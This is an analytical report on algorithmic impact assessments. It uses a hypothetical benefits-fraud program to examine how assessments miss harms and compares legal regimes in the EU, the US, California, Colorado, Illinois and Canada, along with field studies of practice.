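Participants reported how confident they were and how much difficulty they had, but a confident employee can be wrong. Schnitzer and colleagues don't give the share of systems that people classified correctly. Only about 9% of those working alone clicked on the contact details for an expert. The tool's definitions and examples may have been enough for the rest, or some of them may have misclassified their system without knowing they needed help. If the benefits office made such a mistake, it might never ask how the program could affect seasonal workers.

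### Impacts as stand-ins for harms

Even if the team foresees that seasonal workers will suffer, it still has to record this in a form that the office can compare, rate and act on. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) argues that this record can leave out part of the harm, which happens to a particular person in her own circumstances. The assessment measures an impact, a category that organisations, experts and overseers construct and agree to use in place of the harm, and this can differ greatly from the harm itself.

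An environmental assessor estimates how much a project will raise the level of pollutants in a river. That figure doesn't measure the harms, which are illness, inedible crops and a riverbank that nobody wants to visit. To connect the figure to a sick child, the assessor needs a chemist who knows how the toxin moves through groundwater and a clinician who knows what it does to the body. Data & Society gives a simpler example from hiring. The impact might be a difference between a program's error rates for men and women, while the harm is that someone unfairly loses a job.

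A standard measure also leaves out a person's circumstances, so a four-week delay scores the same for a claimant with savings as for one already behind on rent.

Some harms don't show up in any field of an assessment form. Suppose the benefits office's form records the length of delays, the number of honest claimants checked and the number of complaints. A woman whose payment stopped last winter is entitled to claim again this winter, but decides not to because she can't risk another month without money. The form misses her because she isn't waiting for a payment, being checked or complaining. If many people do the same, delays get shorter, investigators check fewer honest claimants and complaints fall, so every figure on the form improves. Metcalf and colleagues connect this kind of problem with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes a worse guide once people aim at improving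 it.

Metcalf and colleagues discuss an assessment of Facebook's effects on human rights in Myanmar, which the consulting firm Business for Social Responsibility carried out for the company in 2018. Critics had accused Facebook of playing a key role in a conflict that forced 650,000 Rohingya people to flee to Bangladesh. The consultants followed international human rights standards and found actual impacts on security, privacy and freedom of expression. One impact was that Facebook might fail to identify and remove accounts that spread hate speech or incited violence. But according to Metcalf and colleagues, the report never mentioned the refugee crisis. The refugees had already fled, so poor foresight can't explain the omission. The consultants were assessing rights, and they could list the affected rights accurately without describing what had happened to anyone.

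Organisations would still struggle without stand-ins. In 2016 the city council of Menlo Park, California, had to decide whether to permit a large development. Its consultants converted possible effects on schools, street safety and jobs into effects on the city's budget, which let the council compare them. Agreed categories also make it easier to say who is accountable for a problem. An official who receives 2,500 separate stories of hardship may not know what to change, whereas a category such as "four-week delays during checks" identifies a rule and the manager who can amend it.

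Metcalf and colleagues accept the need for such categories. They advise keeping each impact as close as possible to the harm, and involving affected people and several kinds of expert in choosing it. The benefits office could count both weeks of delay and households that fall behind on rent, and could ask former claimants why they stopped claiming. These steps would not make the list complete, and Data & Society expects every list of impacts to be partial.

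People may mistake a completed form for a full account. Metcalf and colleagues compare this with official limits on exposure to lead. Regulators once permitted levels that researchers later found to affect children's thinking and behaviour, so anyone who relied on the limits would have concluded that children exposed to those levels were safe.

### Whether people write it down candidly

A team may also foresee a harm and prefer not to record it. One participant in the PRIVY experiment predicted that if developers used the tool, "none of these reports would reach leadership", because developers wouldn't want to get into trouble for missing something. A student in the classroom study, who was confused about the scoring, wanted the Canadian tool to show which other answers would produce a lower score. A department hoping for lighter duties could use the same feature to choose its answers.

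Metcalf and colleagues describe how an organisation that judges its own assessments gradually decides for itself what the law's vague terms mean. Eventually, it may report only that it has carried out an assessment, without describing the system or its effects.

An office can still get a candid record without unusually honest staff if it asks someone outside the project to write the assessment, or publishes the answers. If an official writes "little to no impact" in a public document, a claimant's lawyer can quote it later. Publication could also make people more guarded, which is a reason to combine it with an outside reviewer who can see the project files. Metcalf and colleagues themselves consider self-study better than no study. Remarks by one developer and one student show only how concealment might happen, and field studies of real organisations offer better evidence of how often it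 does.

### Whether anyone acts, and whether the action works

Another participant in the PRIVY experiment said that developers could point out privacy risks, but that leaders would decide whether to deal with them or release the feature anyway. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that an assessment can't hold an organisation to account unless it is submitted to a forum, such as a regulator, that can demand changes.

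Without one, the assessment may even help a bad project go ahead. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023) argues that US environmental impact statements often became justifications for projects. It warns that Canada's questionnaire could similarly become a rubber stamp, because the version it examined consisted largely of yes-or-no questions with no room to elaborate. The current version asks for more written explanation, but the copied justifications in the unemployment insurance assessment suggest this is a weak safeguard.

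Public pressure can make an organisation act when no law does. Facebook removed pages and accounts linked to Myanmar's military, including the commander-in-chief's. Metcalf and colleagues credit both the assessment and public pressure for the removals. But the assessment's finished report can't have prompted the removal of military officials, because it described that removal as already done. A benefits office that delays a few thousand payments probably won't face the international outrage that Facebook did, so its claimants have more need of a rule that requires a manager to respond.

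Even a willing manager may choose a remedy that doesn't work. Participants in the PRIVY experiment rated their own plans effective against 56 of the 72 risks they had identified. The experts were less positive when asked whether the plans addressed the risks, giving an average of 3.86, just short of "slightly agree". Plans averaged 4.37 in the group with the language model and 3.35 in the group with the plain template. In both groups, the plans scored lower than the risks had for relevance. People seem to find it easier to describe a problem than to solve it, although 15 minutes is not long to design a solution.

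The forms may not help much with this. One student complained that many of the Canadian questions about mitigation asked only whether the organisation had a procedure, leaving it to decide what the procedure contained. The benefits office could truthfully answer that claimants can appeal. But an appeal helps only a claimant who understands the letter, has time to reply and can manage without the money until someone decides. Continuing to pay claimants during the check would remove the delay in payment.

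The team can't be sure in advance that a safeguard will work, but it can say what would count as failure. It might write that no more than one in 100 checked claimants should miss a payment during the first three months, and name the person who will count those who do. An audit could then test that prediction on the live system.

### When the system changes

Mehta and colleagues argue mainly that a document written at one moment can't describe a system that keeps changing in response to feedback. Their example is BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot that combined several models and used feedback from its users. Someone who examined one of its models on one day would learn little about how the whole system behaved later.

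The benefits program could change in a similar way. Suppose seasonal workers make up 20% of claimants and commit fraud at the same rate as everyone else, 4%. The program selects them for 1,000 of the 2,500 checks, or 40%. Investigators find 40 frauds among the seasonal workers and 60 among the others. If the company then retrains the program using only a list of confirmed frauds, seasonal workers make up 40% of that list, twice their share of claimants. The new version may rank them higher still, although they are no more likely to commit fraud. A careful developer would compare fraud rates and keep some checks random, but if the original assessment did not cover retraining, nobody may think to ask for these precautions.

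ISO recommends repeating the assessment, while Mehta and colleagues want something closer to continuous documentation. They start from Reward Reports, a format in which designers state what a system should achieve, explain how it uses feedback and log every change. They concede that the format doesn't track performance over time, and suggest adding standard measures and users' comments. They report no trial of the idea, so its cost and benefits are unknown.

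Their objection is weaker for software that stays fixed between updates. An assessment remains a fair description of such software until the next version, although the claimants and the benefit rules may change in the meantime. The office could therefore list in advance the events that would reopen its assessment, such as retraining, a new data source or a connection that stops payments automatically. It would also need a contract requiring the company to announce updates, because a company that can change the program remotely may otherwise do so without the office noticing.

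## When an assessment binds the organisation

A contract can require the software company to announce its updates. The law and the benefits office's own rules determine whether the office must assess the program and act on what it learns.

The least demanding rule requires a *record on file*. The office writes and keeps an assessment, which outsiders see only if the office agrees. With a *published record*, the office still makes its own decision, but claimants and journalists can read its reasons and object. A *gate* holds up the project until a senior manager or an outside official approves it. An *enforced duty* gives a regulator the power to stop the system or fine the office.

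A single regime can combine several of these. Canada's directive, for example, makes departments publish their results and uses the score to decide who must approve the system. A regulator can also fine a company for failing to keep a file, even if nobody would have read it. It therefore helps to ask separately what an organisation must do with its assessment and what happens if it doesn't.

| Regime | Who must assess | When | Who sees the result | Force |
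|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 35 and 36 | Any organisation planning high-risk use of personal data | Before the processing starts | The regulator, if a high risk remains or if it asks | Enforced duty, with a gate for the riskiest plans |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, some lenders and insurers | Before first use, from 2 December 2027 | A national authority; the public sees a summary from most public bodies | Duty to notify; penalties mostly depend on the country |
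| US memorandum M-25-21 (2025) | Federal agencies using high-impact AI | Before use | Agency officials, and the White House budget office if it asks | Gate inside the agency |
| California privacy regulations | Businesses whose use of personal data poses a significant risk | Before the processing starts; by 31 December 2027 for older uses | The state privacy agency gets a summary, and the full text if it asks | Record on file, backed by fines |
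| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that choose to follow it | At planned intervals and before major changes | Whoever the organisation decides, and its certifier | Record on file |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Nobody | – | – | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | The largest AI developers, for catastrophic risks | Before releasing a model | The public sees summaries and a redacted yearly audit | Published record, checked by outsiders and backed by fines |

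### Data protection and the regulator's eight weeks

Of these regimes, the GDPR comes closest to letting an outside regulator decide whether a project goes ahead. Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment when a use of personal data is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. One of its examples is a systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. The benefits program probably fits this example, since the office would score every claimant and withhold money from some of them.

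The office would have to describe what it plans to do with the data and why, judge whether this is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to claimants, and set out its safeguards. It would have to ask claimants for their views only "where appropriate".

If the assessment shows that a high risk would remain despite the safeguards, Article 36 requires the office to consult the data protection regulator before starting the processing. If the regulator thinks the plan would break the GDPR, it has up to eight weeks to give written advice, and can take six more weeks if the case is complex. It can also use its other powers, such as banning the processing.

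The weakness of this gate is that the office itself decides whether the gate applies. Suppose the team promises that an investigator will read every file before stopping a payment, and therefore rates the remaining risk as medium. The regulator may never hear of the program. A more cautious team with the same program and the same promise could rate the risk as high and wait 14 weeks for permission.

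The regulator can still ask for the assessment later. An organisation that fails to carry one out, or to consult when the law requires it, can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But each EU country decides whether regulators may fine its public bodies, so for a benefits office, an order to stop may be the more serious risk.

### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

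The AI Act adds a fundamental rights impact assessment, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, on a European Commission website, gives the original text. Public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, must carry out the assessment for most of the high-risk systems they use that are listed in the Act's Annex III. Anyone who uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance must also do so. An ordinary private employer that sorts job applications with AI has no such duty, although the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use.

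Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The benefits program would probably qualify because a high rank leads the office to withhold payment. The office's lawyers might argue that the program only chooses whom to investigate.

If the duty applies, the office must describe how it will use the program, for how long and how often. It must identify the groups of people likely to be affected, which should include the seasonal workers, and the specific harms they face. It must also explain how humans will oversee the program and what the office will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier assessment or one carried out by the provider. It must update any part that goes out of date.

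The office then sends its results to the national authority that supervises AI systems on the market. Article 27 does not require the authority to reply, so the office could launch the program the next day. Most public authorities must also enter a summary of their findings in a public EU database, though police and migration agencies use a restricted section. Claimants have no guaranteed part in the assessment. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 96*, deployers "could" involve the people and groups with a stake in the system.

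The penalty for skipping the assessment is less clear. Article 99 of the Act lists the breaches that can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The list includes deployers' general duties under Article 26, but not the assessment duty in Article 27. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and added one item to the list, but not Article 27. Each country must therefore decide what penalty to set for a missing assessment.

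Systems that the EU's AI Office supervises are an exception, because the amendments allow fines for breaking any provision that applies to them, listed or not. National authorities can also order an organisation to correct or withdraw a system that breaks the Act's rules and puts people's rights at risk. But they would first have to find out about the system, and an organisation that skips the assessment also skips the notification that would have alerted them.

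### Why the EU postponed the duty

The duty was to begin on 2 August 2026. On 24 July, the EU published the amendments (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026), which moved the start to 2 December 2027.

The amending law gives two main reasons. The technical standards that providers need were late, and so were the national bodies meant to supervise the rules, which made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers had expected. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, meaning one that gives organisations a legal presumption of compliance, appeared only in October 2026.

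This is a better reason for delaying the duties of software companies than those of a benefits office. A company that designs to the wrong standard may have to rebuild its product. A benefits office can describe its claimants and what might happen to them without a technical standard, but it does need an authority to notify and the questionnaire that the AI Office is supposed to supply.

EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), from a network of European digital rights groups, calls the amendments a rollback of safeguards that do not yet apply. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* warns that providers will probably rush non-compliant systems onto the market before the new date. They have a legal incentive to do so, because a high-risk system already in use on 2 December 2027 is exempt from the rules unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply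 in any case.

If the benefits office launched its program in November 2027 and the design stayed much the same, it could check seasonal workers for three winters before the AI Act required an assessment. The GDPR would apply throughout, so the delay is less serious for this office than it appears.

It also makes the quality of the data protection assessment more important. The amendments let deployers refer to that assessment, or copy parts of it, in their fundamental rights assessment, so the office doesn't have to describe the same program twice. But copying won't help the seasonal workers if the office's data protection assessment contains little about equal treatment, which is a common weakness according to the Commission research note that Rijo describes.

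### Rules for US agencies and Californian businesses

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which told US federal agencies how to manage "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. A federal benefits office that uses AI to rank cases for investigation would probably have to count the system as high-impact if investigators withheld payments mainly because of the ranking. If they also read the file and used their own judgment, the office could argue that the ranking was not a principal basis. The office would therefore have an incentive to overstate how independent its investigators are.

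Before using such a system, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefits, the quality of its data, its possible effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the work, and an official signs to accept the remaining risk. OMB gave agencies a year to adopt these practices and told them to stop using high-impact systems that did not comply.

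As written, this is a stronger control than Article 27, because a named official has to accept the risk before the system runs. But the agency's own chief AI officer can waive a requirement by finding in writing that it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report waivers to OMB and publish a summary, but no outside regulator fines it for a poor assessment. The rules are also easier to change than a statute. M-25-21 replaced a memorandum that OMB had issued only a year earlier.

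California regulates businesses instead. Regulations from its privacy agency, in force since 1 January 2026, require a risk assessment when a business uses personal data in ways that pose a significant risk to privacy. These include selling the data and using automated technology for significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans or health care. The business must weigh the risks against the benefits before it starts, review the assessment at least every three years, and update it within 45 days of a material change.

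Businesses keep their own assessments, but by 1 April 2028 they must send the agency summary information about those they carried out in 2026 and 2027, with an executive's attestation. The agency or the attorney general can also require a business to produce the full reports within 30 days.

An early draft of the regulations would have prohibited processing whose risks to privacy outweighed its benefits. In the final version, preventing such processing is the "goal" of the assessment. A business can face a penalty for failing to assess, but a finding that the risks are too great does not by itself make the processing illegal. The regulations cover only businesses, so they would not apply to the public benefits office.

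### Standards that organisations adopt by choice

ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard published in December 2023, requires an organisation to have a process for assessing how AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society. The organisation must document the results but can decide who else sees them. An outside body can certify that the organisation meets the standard. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, explains in more detail how to carry out an impact assessment, but it contains only recommendations.

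ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 42005 are not law, but a contract can make either one binding. The benefits office could refuse to buy from any company without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, or require its supplier to follow ISO/IEC 42005 and hand over the results. The certificate would show that the supplier has a process for assessing its systems, but not that anyone had thought about seasonal workers, who may be mentioned only in the office's own plans.

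### How Colorado removed its assessment duty

In May 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the US. It covered companies that used high-risk AI in decisions about jobs, housing, health care and similar matters. These companies would have had to carry out an impact assessment every year, run a risk management programme and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. They would also have had to keep the assessments on file and give them to the attorney general on demand.

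Colorado's AI Act never took effect. Lawmakers postponed its start from February to June 2026, and LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) recounts that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April to block the act. The attorney general then confirmed that he would not enforce it while a replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

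The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* repeals the entire old part of the code and replaces it with one that contains no duty to carry out an impact assessment. Instead, developers must tell the companies that use their systems about intended uses, known limitations and material updates. Those companies must tell people that they use automated technology in important decisions. If a decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain what part the technology played. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

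Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, if he thinks a violation can be fixed, he must usually give the company 60 days to fix it before taking action. Lawmakers gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need another 0.4 of a full-time post.

Supporters of the change feared overregulation. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) connects their concern with the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and with the EU's delay, and notes that a bipartisan committee recommended the new approach. There is a reasonable case for the change, because a yearly assessment requires work from every company, even those whose systems harm nobody, whereas the duty to explain arises only when a decision goes against someone.

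The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the replacement removes important safety and testing requirements. Besides the assessments, it says, these include risk management programmes, the duty to prevent discrimination and reports to the attorney general. A rejected job applicant can still learn what part the software played in her case, but an employer carrying out an assessment might have checked, before she applied, whether the software rejects most people like her.

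Because the 2024 law never took effect, neither side could show what its assessments had cost or prevented. Under the new law, companies still have one reason to assess their systems voluntarily. They remain liable under existing discrimination law and can't use a contract to pass liability for their own discrimination to someone else. A company that expects to defend its hiring software in court may well want to know beforehand how the software treats different groups.

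The new law probably would not cover the benefits program. It applies to those "doing business" in Colorado, which may not include a public office, and it excludes activities relating to fraud prevention technologies. A claimant who lost a month's rent because of a fraud check might therefore not even have a right under the law to an explanation.

### Yearly outside audits in Illinois

While Colorado was removing assessments of everyday decisions, other states were regulating catastrophic risks. California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing them. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also involve the model doing something such as helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's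 control, so a program that ranks benefit claims would not qualify.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that only Illinois also requires an outsider to check each year whether the developer complies. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, applies this requirement to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended.

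To keep the auditor independent, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making the auditor's fee depend on the findings. The auditor can read unredacted documents and must report any material failure to comply, along with a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish the report within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must generally explain what kind of information it has removed and why.

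The audit addresses two of the problems that weaken self-assessment. An outside auditor can notice that a developer never ran the tests it promised, and the developer can't easily hide this. But the developer still chooses the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous. The auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework, and the act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the framework was strict enough.

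A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company large enough to be covered, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A developer also doesn't have to wait for the audit before releasing a model. It could release one in February without the tests its framework requires, and the public might not learn of this until the auditor reported in December.

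## What happens when organisations carry out assessments

Employees with other duties usually carry out impact assessments, whether the requirement comes from a law, a contract or the organisation's own policy. Researchers have interviewed these employees and read their completed forms. The studies explain fairly well why an assessment changes a project or stalls, but they are weaker evidence of how much harm assessments prevent, because the researchers did not compare similar projects with and without an assessment.

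### What teams find and what they change

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale* (Ashar, Ginena and colleagues, 2024) analyses 107 assessments at a large, unnamed company that streams music and podcasts in more than 180 countries. In 2021 the company set central requirements for teams that build algorithms. Product teams identified their high-priority systems and answered more than two dozen questions about what each system did, what data it used and whom it might harm. A trained colleague helped each team. A researcher also interviewed eight employees, including engineers and product leaders.

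The teams described harms that an outsider would have struggled to guess. One system automatically compiled collections of an artist's music but required a minimum number of tracks, so musicians with small catalogues missed the exposure. Other systems could keep artists with few listeners out of prominent lists, or give worse recommendations in new markets because the company had less data about listeners there. Some harms resembled those at the benefits office. The company's software could mistake honest customers for abusers and make them verify their accounts again, and an error could end a genuine customer's subscription.

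The company had trained its teams to look for two broad kinds of harm: unfair distribution of opportunities or resources, and portrayals that demean or leave out a group of people. This gave the teams a starting point, but no published list of harms matched everything they reported. The academic terms often seemed too vague to prompt a team to test or change anything. For example, a product manager may not know what to do about a "harm of allocation" but can question a rule about the minimum number of tracks.

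Ashar and colleagues credit the assessment process with five changes. The company set up formal projects that improved recommendations and search, gathered better data on the platform's effects, and reduced its data use to what its products needed. Teams added safeguards against promoting content unintentionally, and the assessments informed the company's work on dangerous, deceptive and sensitive material.

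The size of these changes is hard to judge because the study doesn't report how many assessments led to a change, or measure how much the recommendations improved and for whom. The company might have improved its search anyway, since better search is good for business. The reduction in data use is more persuasive evidence that the assessments had an effect, because it went beyond what privacy law required. But the researchers took part in the process they were judging, and even they caution that assessments don't always produce momentum or solutions.

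Assessments can also lead organisations to stop a project, according to some of the people who carry them out. *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra, 2026) reports on interviews with 26 privacy professionals in 17 countries, held between February and April 2025. At least half had carried out 30 or more assessments of how a project uses personal data. One said that their organisation would stop a project if the project as a whole turned out to be high-risk. A second organisation blocked activities whose risks were too high. A third referred serious risks to senior leaders if staff couldn't reduce them in time, and the leaders then had to formally accept them. A fourth let a project go ahead while staff were still putting the safeguards in place.

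The professionals described what they do but not how often, so their accounts don't show whether refusals are common. They also spoke mainly about privacy and data protection assessments. These are older than algorithmic ones, and their record is a useful guide to how the newer kind may fare, particularly because several participants expected to combine the two to save time and money.

### Why findings get stuck

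At the streaming company, many teams could describe a possible harm but lacked measures of it, baselines for comparison and thresholds at which to act.

Suppose the benefits office tests its program on last year's claims. The program wrongly selects 6% of honest seasonal workers for a fraud check, compared with 4% of other honest claimants. A manager who wants to launch can call this a gap of two percentage points, while a critic can say that seasonal workers are 50% more likely to lose a month's pay for no reason. Both are right, and the manager will probably win unless the office has decided in advance what gap it will accept. The streaming teams asked for acceptable thresholds, and for dashboards that would alert them when a system crossed one.

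Privacy professionals have a similar problem judging the assessment itself. Twelve of the 26 had no explicit criterion for whether an assessment was good enough. Nine looked at how well it identified risks and safeguards, and nine at whether it was complete. Completeness is a weak test because, as one participant pointed out, a good template can ensure that people enter all the required information, but not that it is correct.

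Sometimes nobody in the team knows the system well enough to answer the assessment's questions. When the streaming company reorganised, it handed old systems to new teams, who often had little working knowledge of them. Most of what a listener sees comes from several systems, each with its own owner. A team might suspect that data from another team was causing a problem, but have little influence over whether that team fixed it.

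The problem is worse when the other team works for a different company. One privacy professional pointed out that a deployer may have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment but have little power to change a system it bought from a much larger provider. Another complained that suppliers often make their own assessments deliberately vague. The benefits office could therefore correctly identify the risk to seasonal workers but find that only the software company could reduce it.

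Even a team that knows what to do may not have time to do it. The streaming teams lacked engineers to run the recommended tests, and struggled to put the resulting work ahead of other commitments until the company made it an official priority. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of how people in companies try to make AI fair, safe, private and understandable. More than 120 of the studies mentioned that companies often gave such work less priority than other AI development.

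Organisations can also fail to put safeguards in place after everyone has agreed to them. Of the 11 privacy professionals who explained how they check that an organisation has done so, six said they follow up. Another used a strong negotiating position to obtain audit rights, so that independent auditors could check. The other four could see little or nothing of what happened, or had no part in it. Six participants said that organisations don't review assessments after completing them, and one described organisations setting finished reports aside and forgetting them.

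Managers can make staff less likely to put off assessments. The interviews at the streaming company suggest that staff lose motivation when they see an assessment as overhead and are told only that it is "the right thing to do". They were more willing when they had specific tasks, when leaders recognised the work and when it counted in performance reviews. Deng and colleagues likewise report that some companies now include high-quality documentation in employees' performance targets, which keeps people working at a laborious task. The benefits office would have to choose such a target carefully, because rewarding completed assessments could encourage staff to rush. It could instead reward safeguards that work, but it would then have to check them.

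### Whose risks count, and when

An assessment of a fraud program should describe what could happen to claimants, but the people who write it work for the office. Several privacy professionals said that organisations concentrate on risks to themselves. The worst result of a wrongly delayed payment might be a complaint, a bad headline or a fine for the office, but eviction for the claimant. A plan that deals only with the office's risk could improve the letter telling the claimant that her money has stopped without preventing the stoppage.

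Asking claimants would help, but few assessors ask the people affected. Of the 21 professionals who discussed involving the people whose data an organisation uses, 11 said this rarely or never happened. One had never done it because clients saw no reason to, and others mentioned cost and confidentiality. Six treated an employee council as representing the people affected, which makes sense for software that monitors staff but not for software that ranks benefit claims. Five had consulted affected people more directly, for instance about health care products. Participants mentioned methods such as surveys and focus groups, so consultation is practical at least some of the time.

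The streaming company's assessments didn't directly involve people who had experienced harm either, a limitation Ashar and colleagues acknowledge. Deng and colleagues found that more companies have asked users to help test AI products since 2023, but usually through intermediaries such as user researchers, and late in development, when the main features are already final. A claimant who joined the benefits project at that stage could suggest a clearer letter, but would probably be too late to ask why the office stops payments during checks.

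Timing also limits what assessors can change. Five of the privacy professionals said that assessments mostly come as an afterthought, and one added that this makes changes harder. Wairimu and colleagues conclude that a late assessment may mainly document decisions already made. Some of the professionals avoid this by starting early and repeating the assessment as the project develops.

Half of the 26 professionals use a short preliminary check to decide whether a project needs a full assessment, and some projects avoid one at this stage. One professional warned against asking simply whether a project uses personal data, because staff can answer "no" even when it does. Questions about particular kinds of data, such as names or fingerprints, are harder to misunderstand. For the benefits office, "Could this system delay anyone's payment?" would work better than "Does this system make decisions?"

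Wairimu and colleagues recruited the people they interviewed through their own professional networks and referrals, and 19 of the 26 worked in Europe. The participants described their practice from memory. Some sell assessments for a living and may have an interest in describing other people's as careless. The interviews therefore can't establish that 46% of privacy professionals everywhere lack a standard of quality. But people in different countries and industries independently described the same problems, several of which also appeared at the streaming company.

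### How much the public can see in Canada

Most organisations keep their assessments private. Of the 21 privacy professionals who discussed publication, ten said that organisations don't publish their assessments, and only five reported publishing them. Canada's directive, by contrast, requires federal departments to publish the results.

In November 2025 the Canadian government released its first federal register of AI systems. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 organisations. They noticed few completed impact assessments but didn't count them. They also cite the Tracking Automated Government register, a separate project at Western University in Ontario, in which only 4% of 303 automated tools (about 12) had publicly available government assessments.

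The percentage doesn't measure how many departments broke the rule, because the directive covers systems that make or support decisions about people, and many government tools do neither. About 86% of systems in the federal register are for employees, including chatbots, translation software and programs that help write code. Only 21% of entries record any use of personal information. In addition, 44% of systems were still in development, so some may not yet have reached the point at which a department must publish.

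If only 20 of the 303 tools needed an assessment, 12 published assessments would mean that departments had complied in 60% of cases. If 150 tools needed one, the figure would be 8%. To find the real rate, someone would have to decide which systems the directive covers, leave out those whose assessments aren't due yet, and look for an assessment of each of the rest.

The register makes this difficult for an outsider. Das and colleagues' list of the main information in each entry includes the system's purpose, users, developer and data sources, but not a link to an assessment. Many entries give little detail about uncertainty, staff training or how officials should use a system's output. For example, the Canada Border Services Agency uses one program in the register to flag high-risk travellers and goods. The program draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the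 register, yet its entry has almost nothing about how officers interpret the flags. A claimant near the top of the benefits office's list would care most about how officials interpret the system's output.

A published assessment can answer some of these questions. The register also lists what appears to be the unemployment insurance program that officials rated Level I. Readers would learn little more than the program's purpose from the register entry alone, but the assessment gives them specific ratings and reasons they can dispute.

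Other software doesn't appear in the register, at least under its public name. Since 2018 Canada's immigration department has used a tool called Chinook to summarise visa files so that officers can decide them faster. Lawyers complained that officers were relying on the summaries and refusing people for generic reasons. The department says that Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, isn't AI and doesn't make decisions. This may well be accurate, but a refused applicant cares whether the officer read her file, and a spreadsheet can affect that as much as a machine learning model can.

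Das and colleagues studied only the register's descriptions of the systems, and their interpretation depends partly on what they thought an entry should contain. A department may train its officers thoroughly and not mention it, so the study can't show that officials use the systems badly. It does show how little a member of the public could learn from the register.

### A rating of "little to no impact"

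Canada's immigration department has published an assessment of a different system, which sorts temporary visa applications by complexity. The system automatically decides that some straightforward applicants are eligible, but it can't refuse anyone. An officer still screens the eligible applicants for other problems, such as security concerns, and makes the final decision. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Tamura and colleagues (2026) compared the department's assessment with what applicants write online.

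The department rated the system Level II (moderate impact) overall, but rated its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". It argued that the system only sorts applications, automates only favourable findings and follows immigration law.

This is careful work in several ways. The department consulted academics, immigration lawyers and the privacy commissioner's office. Officers don't see the system's analysis, which should stop it from influencing their refusals. The National Research Council, a federal research body, reviewed the model and praised it as clear and well documented. The reviewers recommended trying more complex models, but the department kept its decision trees, which reach a result through a series of simple tests, because they are easier to explain.

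Das and colleagues then collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration. They used software to group the posts by topic and closely read the roughly 160 posts (about 5%) in the three groups specifically about temporary visas.

Applicants wrote about waiting and about guessing what officers wanted. A pregnant woman hoped her parents could come before her due date in November, but the department had already refused them once, and she feared another refusal would count against them. Someone with an urgent job offer needed a permit. Another person described a friend who wanted to change planes in Canada and had reported having C$1,500 for the layover of about four hours. An officer refused the friend's visa, partly because of insufficient funds. Since the refusal letters gave only general reasons, people compared bank balances, family ties and travel histories to work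 out what might succeed.

Das and colleagues conclude that the assessment does not account for the harm of waiting. A delayed visa can mean a missed wedding, job or birth, even if the department eventually grants it. They also argue that faster processing mostly helps people with routine applications, while those with complicated cases keep waiting.

The posts can't establish that the sorting system caused any of this. Officers make the refusals, and long waits might result from staff shortages or a rise in applications. The system may well have shortened the average wait. People also have more reason to post about a refusal than about a visa that arrived on time, and the researchers don't treat the posts as representative.

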